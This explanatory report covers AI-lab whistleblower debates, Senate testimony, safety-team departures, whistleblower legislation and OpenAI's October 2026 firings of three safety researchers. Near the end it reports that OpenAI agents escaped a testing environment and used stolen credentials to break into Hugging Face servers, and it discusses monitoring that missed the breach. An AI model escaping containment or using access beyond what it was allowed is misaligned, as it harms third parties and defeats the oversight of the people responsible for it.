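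Platformer's stronger objection was that the signatories said surprisingly little about what safe development would look like. The letter was about who may speak, and a company could adopt all four of its principles without running any extra tests. Platformer still thought it important that employees be able to talk openly about what they were seeing.

### Confidential information and trust

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the signatories were making "a serious error", although he agreed that some form of whistleblower protection had to exist. He warned that disclosing an AI company's confidential information could be dangerous even when the motive was good. In his view, the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary.

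Achiam also thought the letter's request would undermine an understanding that had served safety researchers well. Company leaders had let them discuss the dangers of AGI in public, he wrote, provided they kept the company's secrets. If product teams came to expect that a safety researcher might sabotage a launch or attack it afterwards, they would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings, leaving them with less information and influence. He would have preferred a narrower request to protect discussion of risk that didn't reveal confidential material.

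Askell disagreed about the meetings. She replied that colleagues at Anthropic actively sought her opinion on ethical concerns before launches, knowing that it could delay or stop them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that people will consult someone who might object to their plans. It is weaker evidence that they will consult someone who might publish their documents, which was Achiam's main worry.

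Achiam's phrase "carte blanche" ignored the limits in the letter. The signatories asked for protection only when disclosing risk-related information, opposed unnecessary disclosure and agreed to use an adequate channel first. But he had a point about the immediate effect. OpenAI had not announced a channel that met all the letter's conditions, so if it had adopted the four principles that day, an employee could have gone straight to the press, judging for herself what was necessary to disclose.

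Mowshowitz, summarising replies by Saunders and Ziegler, wrote that part of the aim was to get companies to create a proper procedure and make sure that people used it. A company that accepted the fourth principle could limit public disclosures by building a good channel, and would have a strong reason to do so quickly. Without that pressure, it could put the work off indefinitely without consequence.

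Achiam's narrower alternative would not have helped the tester with the confidential schedule. It would have let her say that companies should test their models carefully, but not that her own company had failed to. His description of a tolerant industry was also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's old exit agreements.

According to Hilton, OpenAI employees had signed agreements on joining under which they could lose their vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. OpenAI had recently withdrawn that term, and Hilton gave it credit for doing so. But the company could still fire staff who broke confidentiality and sue them for damages.

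Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and expected the threat of leaks to do real damage. He argued that in an emergency, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who sounded the alarm. His approach would discourage frivolous leaks, but also justified ones by employees who could not afford to lose their jobs.

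He and Achiam both worried about information reaching the public, and a regulator that could receive it in confidence would remove much of that problem. The tester could hand over her schedule without showing it to competitors, and an official could demand the remaining records. Mowshowitz favoured such a regulator, but no company could create one, which limits what an appeal to companies can achieve.

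### Saunders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024, William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He attached the text of the Right to Warn letter to his statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024). He told the senators that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. He said he had resigned because he no longer believed that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own.

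His testimony was more specific than the letter. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so. His claim is first-hand and agrees with Aschenbrenner's complaint about security, but neither man published records that would let outsiders verify it.

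Saunders also accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He credited the company with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, and noted that its new model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He worried that hurried testers would miss such an ability in a later system. He had been a member of the Superalignment team, and he backed Leike's complaint about the team's resources.

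In June he and the other signatories had asked companies for voluntary commitments. In September he asked Congress for legal protection for whistleblowers and a clear point of contact in government. He also called for an independent body to oversee the companies and for outside testing of AI systems before and after release, with testers required to share the results.

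## July 2024 to December 2026: more departures, new rules and the OpenAI firings

In July 2024, before Saunders testified, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the head of its preparedness team, to research on AI reasoning. The team tracked and forecast catastrophic risks from advanced models and helped guard against them. OpenAI said Madry would still do core safety work, according to CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*.

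In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an unnamed former senior employee said Madry had at one point been "the only person in there with a safety-focused role who was empowered". Outsiders can't check that judgement, but it explains why the move worried people even though he kept working on safety, since a researcher can study a danger without having any say over a launch.

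### Who left, and why

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of future AGI and that about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named ten of those who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, who had taken over Leike's work in May.

The estimate is useful but rough, because Kokotajlo had left in April and the total depends on whom he counted as an AGI safety researcher. Some former members of the Superalignment team had also moved to groups where they could do similar work. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons, though he thought people were "sort of individually giving up". OpenAI's spokesperson replied with almost the same statement about its safety record that the company had issued in June.

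Prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the safety community exaggerated the threat to humanity. If they are right, losing 14 specialists in a distant danger matters less. But Goldman pointed out that AGI safety researchers had also produced some of the best methods for controlling existing models.

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that the opportunity cost of staying was too high, that his research would have more impact outside the company, that he wanted to be less biased and that he had done what he came to do. Obsolete reported that he also cited limits on what he could publish. Kokotajlo, another former employee, had made a similar complaint in August, describing a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks.

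Brundage also warned that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. OpenAI told CNBC that it fully supported his decision to leave and was grateful for his contributions. His post shows that he thought the danger was serious, but not that he resigned in protest.

Three senior executives, Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, had announced their departures on the same day in September. CNBC did not report any safety grievance behind the departures. Kahn's sources had linked Murati and McGrew, among other managers, to the refusal of computing power for the Superalignment team, so it would be a mistake to count their departures as safety resignations.

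Early in 2026 OpenAI dissolved its seven-person Mission Alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to keep the development of AGI true to the company's mission. Joshua Achiam, who had criticized the Right to Warn letter, led the team. He said the team's research was "wrapping up" and stayed at the company as its "chief futurist", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, which credited Platformer with the news.

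That same week the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that ad revenue would push OpenAI to override its own rules on ads. Like Leike, she objected to commercial pressure, but her concern was users' trust rather than the control of future machines. David Robinson, who had worked on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October for reasons closer to Leike's. He wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, also quoted his view that AI labs should run like nuclear power plants, with layers of redundancy.

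Ryan Beiermeister's case is harder to classify. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denied the accusation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation. The timing is suspicious, but it is also consistent with OpenAI's explanation.

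In 2025, some former OpenAI employees submitted an amicus brief (information or arguments for the judge from people outside a lawsuit) in Elon Musk's case against the company. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them. Lessig, who had represented the Right to Warn group, filed the motion for them, and Fortune listed Hilton and Kokotajlo among the participants. Hilton's old nondisparagement agreement would have forbidden such a public accusation.

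### The complaint to the securities regulator

On 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates the sale of investments, about a complaint they had filed. They alleged that the company's agreements amounted to "systemic violations" of federal law. They based this mainly on Rule 21F-17, which bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency.

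In their 8 August letter to Altman, posted on the U.S. Senate site, members of Congress listed the terms at issue. According to the whistleblowers, OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that OpenAI made staff keep the agreements secret and waive the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI was already reforming, because they feared that AI companies would otherwise keep signalling a "code of silence".

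The complaint was narrower than the Right to Warn letter. For example, an employee whose company cut its safety tests from ten weeks to one could report the cut to the SEC if the company had told investors that the tests lasted ten weeks, since investors might have been misled. If the company had not told investors how long the tests lasted, the cut might not be a securities matter.

### Congress asks about the hotline

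Five senators had questioned Altman on 22 July. Among other things, they asked whether OpenAI itself banned retaliation and provided channels for whistleblowers, as it required its suppliers to do, according to the text from Senator Schatz's office.

Kwon replied on 31 July that in March 2024 OpenAI had introduced an "Integrity Line" for staff to raise concerns anonymously about AI safety or breaches of law and policy. The employee handbook now prohibited retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any government agency. He also said OpenAI had updated its documents in July, after voiding its nondisparagement provisions.

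This went further than the company's public answer to the Right to Warn letter in June, which had mentioned the hotline but no route to regulators. OpenAI still gave staff no route to an independent organisation and no permission to publish confidential information as a last resort. In September, it said its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board.

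The August letter questioned Kwon's assurances. It relied on Field's story of 23 May for OpenAI's promise to stop enforcing the old clauses, but said it was unclear whether staff had enough protection. It asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it.

They also asked which would prevail if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted. For example, the handbook might allow an engineer to send a document to a federal agency, while her confidentiality agreement required the company's consent first. If the contract prevailed, the handbook would do little to protect her.

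### Whom the law protects

California passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in 2025. It includes whistleblower protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had written to OpenAI in August 2024 about its agreements, introduced it with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the bill then went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. It was not law as of mid-October 2026, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass it.

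Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analysed the bill's text in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports the bill. The table compares the bill's terms with the handbook Kwon described and the general position in California.

| Rule | Who may report | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policies, as of July 2024 | Employees | Concerns about AI safety; breaches of law or policy | The company, anonymously if they wish; any government agency |
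| California law in general | Employees | Usually suspected illegality | Government, law enforcement or the employer |
| Federal bill (not in force) | Current and former employees; independent contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law; substantial and specific dangers to public safety, health or national security | The employer; regulators and law enforcement; Congress |

The bill addresses the signatories' main complaint about existing law, because it covers dangers that no statute forbids. An employee would be protected if her belief was reasonable, even if it turned out to be wrong. A company could not use a contract to make her give up these rights, and it could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against her for a protected report.

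The tester with the one-week schedule could send it to a member of Congress. But the clause on dangers also requires that the company failed to "appropriately respond", which the bill does not define. Her employer could add two days of testing and argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove the phrase, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

If the company fired her, she would have to show only that her report was a contributing factor. She could win back her job and twice her lost pay, with interest. On a salary of $300,000, a year out of work would bring her $600,000 before interest. She would be less certain to recover equity she had not yet earned, because the case law is unsettled and the bill doesn't mention equity explicitly. That is a serious gap at a company that pays its staff largely in equity.

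Gitau and colleagues also propose that courts should presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. That presumption would have helped Beiermeister if her objections counted as protected reports.

The bill would not protect the tester if she gave the schedule to a newspaper. Gitau and colleagues would allow public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Their proposal resembles the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, but a court could decide whether a channel had failed.

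Congress may deal with the subject in a larger law instead. Representative Obernolte's office released a discussion draft in June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that has a section against retaliation. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three other bills that would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. It would be more useful to send the tester's schedule to a regulator with its own technical staff than to most existing agencies.

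### The firings of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, six days to examine what had happened.

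The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, a safety researcher, was the company's technical contact for that inquiry, and his colleague Balesni also worked on it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team who had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up.

OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required. The company later wrote on X that it had reached this conclusion after "a thorough investigation", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

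OpenAI gave NPR more detail for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It said each of the three had violated policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also supplied an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the recommendations the three had made. OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

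The three had set out their side in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, which they published on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the technology news site The Information, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that such abrupt firings were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict auditors' access. They urged OpenAI to keep its models' behaviour open to human monitoring, let outside auditors work inside the company and protect open discussion.

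Each also described the exit separately. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. By his account, OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing and gave no example. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

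Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. According to the joint letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. He believed the company fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", and he invited it to put any specific concerns in writing.

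Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it even though she asked them to when she no longer needed it. That explains why she still had access but doesn't settle whether she opened the inbox after the recruiting work ended, which would matter most under an ordinary privacy policy.

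The two sides disagree less about the events than their statements suggest. OpenAI did not tell Forlini that contact with METR was a reason for the firings, but it told NPR that the misconduct "went beyond" work with an evaluator, which implies that this work was part of it. That is consistent with what Korbak says he heard. It is still unclear whether Korbak told METR anything he had no authority to share, and OpenAI has published nothing that would let an outsider judge.

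Two press reports slightly support the company's version. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which would be sensitive. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI also reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. This setting deletes messages after a set time, which makes it harder to check what the researchers sent him, but many people use it for privacy, and it isn't evidence that they shared a secret.

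Balesni's defence is very similar to the one Aschenbrenner gave after OpenAI fired him in 2024. Either OpenAI has twice punished harmless exchanges with outside experts, or its researchers and managers disagree about what counts as removing the sensitive details. OpenAI could reduce such disagreement by writing down what staff may tell an auditor.

### Why a safety group may be the wrong recipient

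Representative Greg Casar of Texas said OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". The law is less favourable to the researchers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who said the law generally protects Californians who report to the government, law enforcement or within their own company. He knew of no law that protected disclosure to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the researchers.

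A private group, unlike a regulator, cannot compel a company to act, and the employee alone would decide which group to trust with the company's secrets. But groups such as METR may understand a technical warning better than the agency entitled to receive it.

It is unclear whether the federal bill would have changed the outcome. It does not list private evaluators among the people staff may report to. Gitau and colleagues want it to cover evaluators who report on an AI company, but that would protect METR's employees, not an OpenAI employee who talks to them. The bill does protect assistance with "any investigation" connected to a protected report. Korbak's lawyers could argue that this covers METR's inquiry, although OpenAI commissioned it and no public authority ran it.

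The word "whistleblower" also fits poorly with the researchers' own defence. They say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. If that is true, they made no external disclosure that a whistleblower law could protect, and their complaint is that OpenAI dismissed them on a pretext. A legal claim might then depend on concerns they had raised inside the company, which California law can protect.

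Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked the company to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Altman had until 13 November to answer.

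The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face breach. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that in a replay of the breach, its new monitors had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than a live incident because the engineers already know what happened, but the result suggests the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring.

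AI companies were also finding it harder to refuse outside inspection. In early December, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House task force had given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. More employees will soon do the job Korbak did, and they will need to know what they are allowed to say.
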